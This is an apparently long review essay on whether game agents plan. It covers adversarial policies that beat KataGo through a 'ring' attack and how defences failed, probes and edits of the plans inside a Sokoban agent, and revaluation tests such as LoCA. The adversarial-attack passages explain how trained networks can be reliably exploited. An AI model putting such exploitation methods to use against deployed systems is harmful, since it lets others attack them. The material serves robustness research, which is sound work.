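The adversary beats KataGo, which plays better than human professionals, but loses to human amateurs. This is good evidence that it wins by exploiting a particular flaw in KataGo, not by playing well. Scripted opponents that the researchers wrote for comparison did poorly against the modified KataGo, so strange play alone isn't enough to beat it.

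Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but its search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its new opponents. People had much more success with the method. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help during play. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is an enormous advantage. Other people have since used the method to beat several more programs.

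### A ring of stones

The weakness concerns capture, the most basic rule in Go. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

In this invented example on a 7 × 7 board, White's stones (○) form a closed ring, with black stones (●) both inside and outside it.

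```
    a b c d e f g
 7  . ● ● ● ● ● .
 6  ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ●
 5  ● ○ ● ● ● ○ ●
 4  ● ○ ● ● ● ○ ●
 3  ● ○ x ● ● ○ ●
 2  ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ●
 1  . ● ● ● ● ● .
```

The point marked x is the last liberty of both the white ring and the black stones inside it. If White plays there first, the eight black stones are captured and the ring is safe. If Black plays there first, White loses all 16 stones. A few moves earlier, when some points outside the ring were still empty, White had plenty of time to capture the stones inside. White's mistake is to keep playing elsewhere while Black fills those outside points.

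The adversary gets KataGo to build a much larger ring and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then drops sharply, often one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer and then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. This suggests that the network processes closed rings in a distinctive way, though it doesn't explain why the network evaluates them as safe.

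### Three defences

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defence and two others would hold against newly trained adversaries.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo instead uses a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups.

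| Defence | New adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
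| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder and usually stopped the adversaries they were designed for. But a victim that had learned to handle one kind of ring could still lose to one of a different size or with a different group inside. People barely notice these differences and find all the variants about equally easy to defend against.

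The vision transformer also misjudged rings, even on boards as small as 11 × 11, so convolutional networks aren't the sole cause of the error. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only plays opponents with the same blind spots.

In the gift attack, KataGo sacrifices two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The sacrifice wouldn't have helped even without the rule. So the failures aren't limited to long sequences or to rings, although this attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

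These tests end with KataGo's network from May 2024 and can't show whether current versions have the same weakness.

### Why more search helps only partly

Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo could foresee the capture if it had far more time to search. The adversary's success rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, a search that takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. The overall decline is clear, but the exact 95% interval for the 72% figure runs from about 58% to 84%, so we can't be confident that the last tenfold increase helped.

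Ten million visits are too few to search every sequence of three moves in Go. A position offers about 250 moves, so there are 250³, or about 15.6 million, such sequences. KataGo searches deeper because its network narrows the search to a few promising moves. If it followed only three options at each step, ten million visits would reach nearly 15 moves deep.

The search therefore relies on the network both to choose which moves to examine and to judge the positions at the end. If the network evaluates a ring as safe, it gives little weight to the moves that attack or rescue it, and it rates the resulting positions as wins. More search eventually corrects this, but often too late. Something similar may have happened with Lee's move 78, because a program that gives a reply a 1 in 10,000 chance will spend little of its search on it at first.

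The adversary did best with 128 to 600 search visits, and more did not help. So it may mostly be following a habit that training reinforced because it beat KataGo, even if luring an opponent into building a ring over dozens of moves looks like a deep plan to a spectator.

### Wrestlers, crowds and exploiters

The method grew out of work on simulated sports. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against humanoid agents that had learned wrestling and other contact games by self-play, without any search. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker learned to collapse on the ground in an odd posture, and the runner often fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, it did much better against this adversary, though worse against normal blockers. Observing the posture evidently disrupted the runner.

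Those agents were worse than people at their games, but the results from Go make it hard to believe that more skill would have removed their weaknesses. The results also show that search doesn't prevent such weaknesses, though Wang and colleagues found programs harder to exploit when they searched more.

An agent can beat large numbers of human opponents and still have a weakness that the right method would exploit every time. In 2019 OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the video game Dota 2 that, unlike AlphaGo, did not use search. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. That is impressive evidence of skill, but the percentage doesn't show whether the 40 or so defeats were isolated accidents or whether some came from a method that would work every time. People had also used KataGo for about three years, as a playing partner and to analyse games, apparently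 without finding the ring attack.

Even the strongest human players may not look for such weaknesses. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat it, but others had already done so with the ring attack. The Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) puts his chance of winning at the start of the deciding game at 99%, but adds that KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who had the same handicap. According to the report, he won that game by avoiding fights and securing territory. His victory shows his strength at normal Go and has little bearing on whether KataGo still misjudges rings.

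DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Its developers had trained "exploiter" agents to find weaknesses in the main agents, which then learned to fix them. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with such a league may produce more robust agents than self-play, though it is more expensive. But the nine-round arms race in Go suggests that an agent which beats all its training partners may still lose to a new exploiter. To test for this, researchers have to freeze the finished agent and train a new adversary against it.

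### What a reliable blunder refutes

If KataGo had a general grasp of when groups are safe, it would be very unlikely to lose most of its games through the same elementary mistake. The ring attack is therefore strong evidence that it lacks one. A superhuman record can't establish such a grasp, because a program can win nearly every normal game with a concept of safety that works only for the shapes those games produce.

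The attack is much weaker evidence about whether KataGo looks ahead in ordinary positions. KataGo can choose moves because of their predicted consequences and still be badly wrong about some of those consequences. The attack also doesn't show that move 37 was a fluke, because AlphaGo could have been right about that position even if it would have misjudged a ring.

An unfamiliar picture might explain the failures in the altered Pong and Breakout games, but the Go adversary makes only legal moves, and the rules and the board stay the same. The positions are rare in normal play, but a program that understood the rules of capture in general should cope with them.

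Move 37 showed that people have blind spots too, since generations of professionals had studied Go without considering such a move in such a position. But people recover more easily than KataGo did. Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, whereas KataGo still lost to variants of it after training on many examples.

But nobody has attacked a human player this way. Wang and colleagues could play unlimited games against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, and could query its network to predict its response in any position. A person would notice the trick after a few losses. If researchers could stop a professional from learning and train an adversary against them for months, they might well find a sequence of moves that fooled the professional every time.

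## Sokoban: when a model-free agent may be called a planner

Unlike AlphaGo, a model-free agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has no built-in search algorithm, yet it solves puzzles that seem to require planning. Researchers have tested this agent's behaviour and also traced much of the computation inside its network, so Sokoban offers a rare chance to check whether behavioural tests for planning give the right answer.

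### Pushes that can't be undone

In the usual research version of Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The player can push one box at a time but can't pull. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the puzzle usually becomes unsolvable.

Even a push onto a target can make a level unsolvable. Suppose a target lies at the bend of a narrow passage, and the player needs to walk through the passage to reach the other boxes. Pushing a box onto this target earns a point immediately, but the box can never move again and blocks the way.

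The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off, and earns 10 for finishing the puzzle. Every step has a small cost. With the usual discount of 0.97 per step, a 10-point bonus that is 30 steps away is worth

10 × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 4.0

points now, so it's a bad idea to give it up for a single point. An agent can learn a habit of keeping boxes out of empty corners. It's harder to learn a habit that covers the bend in the passage, because whether that push is a mistake depends on where the other boxes are.

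Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, so no known method efficiently solves puzzles of every size. But this doesn't prove that an agent needs planning to solve small puzzles with four boxes.

### Three behavioural criteria

Guez and colleagues, who judged planning by its effects and not by its mechanism, proposed three things that a planning agent should be able to do:

- Generalise to new situations. There are far too many Sokoban layouts for a network to learn a separate response to each, but a planner can work out what to do in the layout it faces.
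- Learn from relatively little data. The rules of a game are often easier to learn than the value of every position, and a planner can use the rules to work out the values.
- Make good use of extra thinking time, especially where mistakes are irreversible.

Their main network is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is recurrent, so its memory carries over from one step to the next. This memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each action. The network has no component for predicting or comparing futures, although a memory shaped like the board suits this kind of puzzle.

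The researchers trained agents on 900,000 levels and tested them on held-out levels from the same generator. They compared DRC with feedforward networks, which have no memory and compute each action afresh from the current screen, and with several networks designed for planning. These are the results after a billion steps of training:

| Agent | Designed for planning? | Held-out levels solved |
|---|---|---|
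| DRC(3,3) | No | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep feedforward network | No | 96% |
| CNN, a simpler feedforward network | No | 92% |
| I2A, which simulates futures with a learned model | Yes | 84% |
| LSTM, whose memory isn't laid out like the board | No | 74% |
| ATreeC, a network structured like a search tree | Yes | 57% |
| VIN, a network structured like a planning algorithm | Yes | 56% |

I2A had solved 90% of levels in its original study, under somewhat different conditions. Even so, I2A, which explicitly simulates the future, did worse than two networks with no memory, so the score alone can't show which agents plan.

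DRC(3,3) also performed well with more boxes than it was trained on. Its success rate fell by 3.5% when there were seven boxes instead of four. The rate fell by 18.5% for DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer that runs once per step. An earlier study had reported a 34% fall for I2A.

To measure how well the networks learned from limited data, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on only 10,000 levels. The generalisation gap was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1). With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they had trained on. The researchers think this is because a large set includes easy levels, which help an agent progress to harder ones.

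The thinking-time test made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each puzzle. It used medium-difficulty levels, selected by keeping only puzzles that a DRC(1,1) network failed ten times when its memory was wiped at every step. Waiting enabled the DRC agents to solve about 5% more of these levels, but a simple LSTM did not improve.

### Can a reactive policy pass?

The generalisation test doesn't clearly separate planners from strong reactive policies, since the ResNet solved 96% of new levels. The two networks differ more on harder levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own versions of both for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. DRC(3,3) solved 99.3% of ordinary levels and the ResNet solved 97.9%. On medium levels, the figures were 76.6% and 59.4%. But this is a difference of degree, and there is no obvious score above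 which an agent must be planning.

The data test is even less useful for this purpose, because it compares two recurrent networks of different sizes. Guez and colleagues also trained the two networks to copy an expert's moves, and DRC(3,3) again generalised better. Its advantage may therefore come from an architecture that suits the puzzle, whether or not the network plans.

The thinking-time test is the only one of these tests that a memoryless policy is bound to fail. A feedforward network repeats the same calculation if the screen doesn't change, so waiting can't help it.

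An agent could pass the test without planning. Its network might be refining something else, such as an estimate of how dangerous each push is. The simple LSTM is a weak control for this, since it was a much worse player and may have lacked other abilities too. A network might also need several steps to combine information from different parts of the board, but this seems unlikely to explain much of DRC(3,3)'s improvement. Information can move at least one square each time it passes through a layer, so with nine passes per step, it can cross an 8 × 8 board before the agent's first action.

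Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving their agent six waiting steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and the improvement was greater for puzzles with longer solutions. In the levels that it solved only after waiting, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps earlier when it didn't wait. In one such level, it blocked one box's route while pushing another towards a target, but after waiting, it moved the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

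Giving the agent more time doesn't always help. The benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 waiting steps, and the agent solved one unusual level with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, then carries on with the puzzle. They call this "pacing". Training didn't eliminate it, even though each step reduces the agent's reward and delays the points for finishing.

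They argue that pacing gives the network time to improve its plan before it makes an irreversible push. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. Some cycles have other causes. For example, the agent also circles after making a puzzle unsolvable. They therefore ran several controls.

If the agent paces in cycles to gain time, it should pace less when it has already had time. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.

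The researchers also stopped the agent just as it was about to begin a cycle and made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle had taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path it had taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, which is the median length of a full solution to an ordinary level. So the agent usually gained nothing from walking the cycle that it couldn't have gained by standing still.

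The original agent couldn't choose to wait, but in another experiment the researchers trained new agents that could, with three seeds for each setting. The penalty for moving was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for waiting ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. The agents waited more when the penalty for waiting was smaller, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or walking in circles stayed about the same. This is good evidence that walking in circles is mostly a way of stalling. If the agents had done it by accident, the extra waiting should have added to the circling instead of replacing it.

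A comparison of the network's plans during pacing is less convincing. The accuracy of plans read from the network's memory rose by 0.96 percentage points per step while the agent paced, and by 0.60 at similar moments in other episodes. But the plans were only 51% accurate when pacing began, compared with 68% in the other episodes, so they had more room to improve.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers a theory of how behaviour like pacing can arise. Model-free training can reinforce actions that change only the agent's internal state, if those actions lead to better choices later and the initial policy already contains abilities for them to trigger. The agent doesn't need to represent the benefit of thinking. Taufeeque and colleagues found little sign that their network represents whether it is pacing. Pacing could therefore be an unplanned habit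 that gives the agent more time to plan.

### Reading a plan from the network

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. For each possible answer *k*, it calculates a score

l_k = w_k · g

where *g* is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the researchers fit to recorded examples. The probe's answer is the one with the highest score. Because the calculation is so simple, a successful probe suggests that the network has already done most of the work.

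Bush and colleagues trained probes on their own DRC(3,3) agent to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each of the simplest probes took as input only the 32 activations for one square in one layer.

As a control, similar probes were trained on the picture of the board instead of the network's activations. If these had done equally well, the original probes could have been computing the predictions themselves. The probes trained on the activations did far better, and their predictions, combined across the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

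In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, a probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. A reactive agent's activations might predict its next move, but it would be surprising if they also predicted a push 50 steps later, after several other boxes had moved.

Still, information can be present in a network without affecting what the agent does. The Capture the Flag agents' internal states also predicted the near future, but nobody showed that the agents acted on those predictions. To find out whether the Sokoban agents use their plans, researchers have to change the plans and see whether the agents' behaviour changes too.

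### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers then added a probe's weights to the activations for particular squares:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

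| What the researchers tried to redirect | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, with probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent, with random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box, with probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box, with random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random baseline matters because random weights often made the agent take the long route too, though their effect varied greatly from one set to another. The probe weights worked much better, especially in layer 3.

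A possible objection is that the "never" weights made the short route look blocked, as if by a wall. If so, the agent would still have had to find the other route, but the edit would have changed how the agent perceived the board, not its plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection. On standard hard levels, they tried to change the direction in which the agent would push a box from its current square. They made the smallest change to the activations that raised the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen level, and this worked in 49.3% of cases. Edits based on a probe for the agent's movements worked in only 7.1%, so the network seems to plan mainly in terms of where the boxes will go.

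They also report a "best-case" figure of 82.5%, which counts a success if the edit works for any of the three alternative directions. They introduced this measure because edits that would get a box stuck seemed less likely to work. That pattern would be further evidence of foresight, but the higher figure doesn't establish it, because three independent attempts that each succeed 49.3% of the time would produce at least one success in about 87% of cases.

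After the edits stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. An agent that was simply replaying a stored sequence could not have done this.

### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the 2024 network builds its plans. They didn't need probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square, and 59 of them store parts of the plan. In one of these "path channels", a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box to the right from there.

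To test this interpretation, the researchers repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing just 37 of them, chosen at random, still reduced the success rate by 41.3%. Directly editing the channels for box movements changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, slightly better than the best-case result with a probe.

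The network builds a route in several overlapping stages:

1. Parts of the network that respond to boxes and targets activate path channels on nearby squares.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend these activations from square to square. Some extend a route forwards from a box, and others extend one backwards from a target. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that make a turn.
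3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a route from going through them.
4. When routes in different directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the others and the strongest wins.

The kernels connect each push to the square where the box will end up, so the agent learned part of a model of the rules even though its training was model-free.

Bush and colleagues had already suggested that the agent plans in both directions and revises routes that don't work. Their evidence was pictures of plans developing in selected levels, many of them hand-designed. Like a clip of a Breakout tunnel, these pictures don't show how often the behaviour occurs. The later study explains the behaviour in terms of the network's weights and provides a count of how often it occurs.

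In one 20 × 20 level, the network backtracked after a route growing backwards from the target went up, turned right and hit a wall. The negative activation at the wall spread back along the route and weakened it, and an alternative branch took over and led to the box. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network instead produced a route straight through the wall.

They then made the same change in 512 levels, at moments when a route had weakened sharply next to a negative activation. The change prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% of cases in channels that store moves in roughly the next ten steps. They suggest, plausibly, that negative activations also have other functions in the short-term channels, but they didn't repeat the test with those cases removed.

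The detailed analysis covers one network. Four others, trained from different seeds, also had path channels and kernels that extend routes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three papers on the network's internals, so the studies aren't fully independent, but Bush and colleagues trained their agent separately.

### A plan without a search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. Searching means comparing several plans, even incomplete ones. An agent that always produced a single route and followed it, for example, would have a plan without searching.

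The researchers found strong evidence that the network forms a plan, but they couldn't find it searching among alternatives. They looked for numbers in the network that might represent the value of each competing plan and found none. The agent's need for thinking time was also only weakly related to how many positions A\*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine to solve the same puzzle. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search.

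The 2025 findings count against that conclusion. The network can represent two possible routes for a box at once, extend both, and abandon one that hits a wall, and the stronger route can suppress the other. This fits the 2024 definition fairly well, since that definition allows for incomplete plans. The earlier tests may have missed it because they looked for a separate value for each plan, while the network compares routes through the strength of their activations. There is also no reason to expect the puzzles that are hard for A\* to be hard for a network that works this way.

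However, the network's evaluation of routes is crude. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a level with two routes to a target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. They edited its starting memory so that each route was missing only two squares. The network chose the longer route, even though every extra step costs reward. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, it chose the shorter.

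The network usually takes the short route because a short route takes less time to complete. It searches for a route that works, with a built-in bias towards short ones, and doesn't seem to add up the reward from each plan and pick the larger total. This process is much simpler than AlphaGo's comparison of predicted results.

The 2025 paper goes further and calls the network a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but to test the claim about goals, researchers need to change an outcome's value after training.

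### Which criteria hold up

The best support for treating thinking time as a sign of planning comes from inside the network. When Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five steps, the plan in its memory became steadily more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent also formed longer plans while it waited. These results make it much less likely that the agents were using the time to refine something unrelated to planning.

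Bush and colleagues also tested their agent after every million steps of early training. The agent began to benefit from extra time at about the stage when probes could first decode its plans. This timing is weaker evidence, because most abilities improve during training and so tend to improve together.

An agent can plan and still fail the thinking-time test. Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet can't benefit from waiting, because it computes its plan from scratch at every step, in a single pass through its layers. Yet a probe predicted its future box movements about as well as those of DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in another ResNet, including that they could redirect it by editing its early layers. They also trained a recurrent agent that solved only 0.8% more medium levels with extra time, but whose plans they could read and change. So a small benefit from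 extra time, or none, is poor evidence that an agent doesn't plan.

If such networks plan within a single step, they aren't purely reactive, so the ResNet's 96% in the generalisation results doesn't show that a reactive policy can do almost as well as a planner. None of these studies looked for plans inside the simpler CNN that solved 92%, so we don't know whether it succeeded without planning.

The kernels help explain why planning lets DRC generalise. The same kernels operate on every square, so they can build routes through unfamiliar layouts. They also help explain its failures. On a simple zigzag course, the 2024 network could push boxes to their targets on boards of up to 15 × 15 squares, but it failed on larger ones however long it waited. Its path activations fade with distance, and it had trained only on small boards. When the researchers multiplied certain memory weights by 1.2,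 it solved zigzags of up to 25 × 25. An agent that fails on a larger puzzle may therefore still have been planning on smaller ones.

Learning from few levels has the least support as a sign of planning. None of the studies compared the internal plans of agents trained on large and small sets of levels, so we don't know whether the agents that learned more efficiently did so because they planned.

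These results make DRC's Sokoban play one of the clearest cases of foresight in a model-free agent. The network represents where boxes will go many steps later, and changing that representation changes what the agent does. But these results don't show that agents in other games plan ahead. Even when Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on a small version of Pac-Man, they found little trace of the plans for the agent's own route that they had found in Sokoban. Probes that predicted only the next 16 steps worked better, but the researchers call these results very preliminary.

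They also suggest how to apply their method to Breakout. Researchers would train probes to predict which bricks an agent will remove with its next ten hits, check whether the predicted bricks come to form a tunnel, and then edit the network to make the agent dig somewhere else. They did not run this experiment.

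## Changing the goal after training: tests borrowed from animal psychology

Researchers could redirect the Sokoban agents because they could read and edit the networks' activations. Animal psychologists can often observe only behaviour, so they test for foresight by changing how much an outcome is worth to the animal. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the classic version, outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenters then make one flavour unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. Finally, they let the animal press the levers again but deliver no pellets.

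After one of two pellet flavours has been paired with illness, an animal that presses a lever to get a particular pellet should immediately prefer the lever for the other flavour. An animal that presses only from habit should treat the two levers alike, because nothing has happened at either lever to weaken the habit. The second lever helps rule out a general loss of appetite from the illness, which would reduce pressing on both. The experimenters deliver no pellets during the test, because the animal could use them to learn by trial and error that one lever had become a bad choice.

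Animals can pass this test early in training but fail it after much more practice, so an action can start as a choice made for its outcome and turn into a habit. Game agents practise far more than laboratory animals, so it would be worth testing copies of an agent saved at several points in its training.

Experimenters can also make an outcome more valuable. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes experiments, reviewed by the psychologist Edward Tolman, in which rats explored a maze that contained no food. When food appeared, they soon did about as well as rats that had found food there from the start, so they had evidently learned the layout before the food appeared.

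### A corridor with two goals

Suppose a gridworld is a single row of nine squares. An agent starts in the middle and can't turn back once it sets off. It earns 4 points for reaching the left end and 2 for reaching the right end, with a discount of 0.9 per step. After training, going left is worth 4 × 0.9³, or about 2.92, and going right about 1.46, so the agent goes left.

Researchers now cut the reward at the left end to 1. They place the agent on the square beside that end a few times, so that it learns only about the new reward, and then return it to the middle. A planner that knows the corridor calculates that going left is now worth 0.73 and goes right on its first trip.

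A model-free learner has to correct its cached values one move at a time. Even if every correction is complete, the news travels back only one square per trip:

| | Beside the left end | Two squares away | Three squares away | Setting off left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 4 | 3.6 | 3.24 | 2.92 |
| After learning the new reward | 1 | 3.6 | 3.24 | 2.92 |
| After one trip from the middle | 1 | 0.9 | 3.24 | 2.92 |
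| After two trips | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.92 |
| After three trips | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The learner makes three bad trips before it first goes right. With a longer corridor or smaller corrections, it would make many more.

Researchers can also change where a move leads while keeping the rewards the same, for example by adding a trapdoor just before the left end. This test identifies an agent that has stored where each direction leads and looks up what that place is currently worth. Such an agent adjusts to a new reward at once, but after the trapdoor is added it still expects left to lead to the left end. It has foresight, since it acts on a represented outcome, but it doesn't compute a sequence of moves.

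### The Local Change Adaptation test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this idea into a test for RL methods, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, far apart. Around T1 is a small zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains with T1 worth 4 and T2 worth 2 until its estimates settle.
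2. T1's reward drops to 1, and the agent trains only inside the zone around T1.
3. The agent trains in the whole environment with the new rewards. At regular intervals, the researchers pause training, start the agent roughly midway between the goals, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

The score is a regret, which measures how much extra training the agent needs in the third phase:

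regret = Σ (1 − f_i) · Δ

Here f_i is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches T2 in test *i*, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that fails completely for 10,000 steps and then always succeeds has a regret of 10,000. An agent that heads for T2 from the start of the third phase has a regret of zero.

On a grid of 25 by 4 squares, the model-free methods Q-learning and Sarsa(λ) had regrets of about 39,500 and 14,900. A method that learned a model of the grid and used it to recompute the value of every square had a regret of zero. Its regret stayed at zero when it learned its model ten times more slowly, or when irrelevant information made the grid seem five times larger. The test therefore separates planning from fast learning, which ordinary learning curves often don't.

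Having a model wasn't enough, though. A method that used the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current square had a regret of about 1,700. In another experiment, replacing a model that predicted one step ahead with one that predicted five raised the regret from about 1,700 to 34,800. What an agent will see in five steps depends on what it does in the meantime, so the longer predictions still reflected its old habit of heading for T1.

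van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and searches with it. They used a public reimplementation and trained it on MountainCar, with a second goal at the bottom of the hill. Its best regret was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). MuZero's method had mastered Atari games, yet it didn't fully adjust to one changed reward on a hill.

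### Why the measure became pass or fail

MuZero's score does not show that it is close to planning, as *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) explains. In the third phase the agent can visit the whole environment again, so almost any RL method will adjust eventually. How quickly it does so may depend on how it explores or represents what it sees. A regret of zero is informative, but the size of a larger regret is weak evidence about planning.

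The original score also depended on the time limit and on where the test episodes began. In an unpredictable environment, even a perfect agent would sometimes end up at the wrong goal. In the revised test, Wan and colleagues measure the agent's average return from starting points throughout the environment. An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible return in the second phase, while it is still training only around T1. The test is inconclusive for an agent that never mastered the original task.

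Comparing agents with each other instead of with the best possible return could mislead. On one grid, Sarsa(λ) earned more after the change than two of the model-based methods, even though it hadn't adjusted at all. It kept walking to T1 for a single point, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn models from images, on a simulated arm that has to reach one of two targets, and both failed. Both methods keep training on a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and the buffer was full of records in which T1 was still worth 4. When the researchers emptied the buffer as the reward changed and refilled it with a little random experience, DreamerV2 learned the new reward for T1 but forgot the rewards elsewhere. A simpler method, adaptive linear Dyna, did pass on a version of MountainCar. It represented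 the task in a way that let it learn about one place while barely changing its predictions about others.

A year later, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, largely solved the problem by deleting only the old records that were close to new ones. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 had predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1. With local forgetting, it predicted about 1, the correct value, and retained what it had learned about T2. Averaged over ten runs, both DreamerV2 and PlaNet now passed the test.

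PlaNet chooses actions by searching through predicted futures, and it failed in 2022 because its predictions were out of date. The failures that year were therefore not evidence that these agents ignored their predictions. Researchers should check that an agent has learned about the change before treating a failed revaluation test as evidence of habit.

Passing the test also doesn't show that an agent looks ahead when choosing actions. As *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* points out, agents in DreamerV2's family don't compare possible futures when they act. They use the model during training to generate imagined experience that improves the policy. DreamerV2 can therefore pass because imagined experience has already replaced its old habits with new ones. In that case, the training system does the planning, and the finished policy may still be reactive.

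Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues say that passing is impossible without an internal model of the world, but this is true only if a store of past experience counts as one. In the corridor, a model-free learner could three times replay the early steps of an old trip to the left, and its value estimate for the middle square would then reflect the new reward without the agent moving. This would work only if the learner had already discarded its record of earning 4 points at the end, which is what local forgetting does.

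LoCA does not seem to have become a routine check since then. The 2026 discussion relies on Wan and colleagues' experiments and adds no new ones. It also notes that the test is narrow, covering only a local change of reward.

### Revaluation on every trial

Devaluation yields little data per subject because an animal's taste for a food is hard to spoil more than a few times. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which values change throughout the experiment. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to state *a* on 70% of trials and to state *b* on 30%, while B does the reverse. In each state the person chooses again and may win money, and the chances of winning drift slowly.

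The informative trials are those on which a choice has its rarer result. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in *b* and wins. A habit learner will tend to repeat A, because A came before a win. A planner will tend to switch to B, which is the better way to get back to *b*. If both states were worth 0.5 and the win raises *b* to 0.6, then

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
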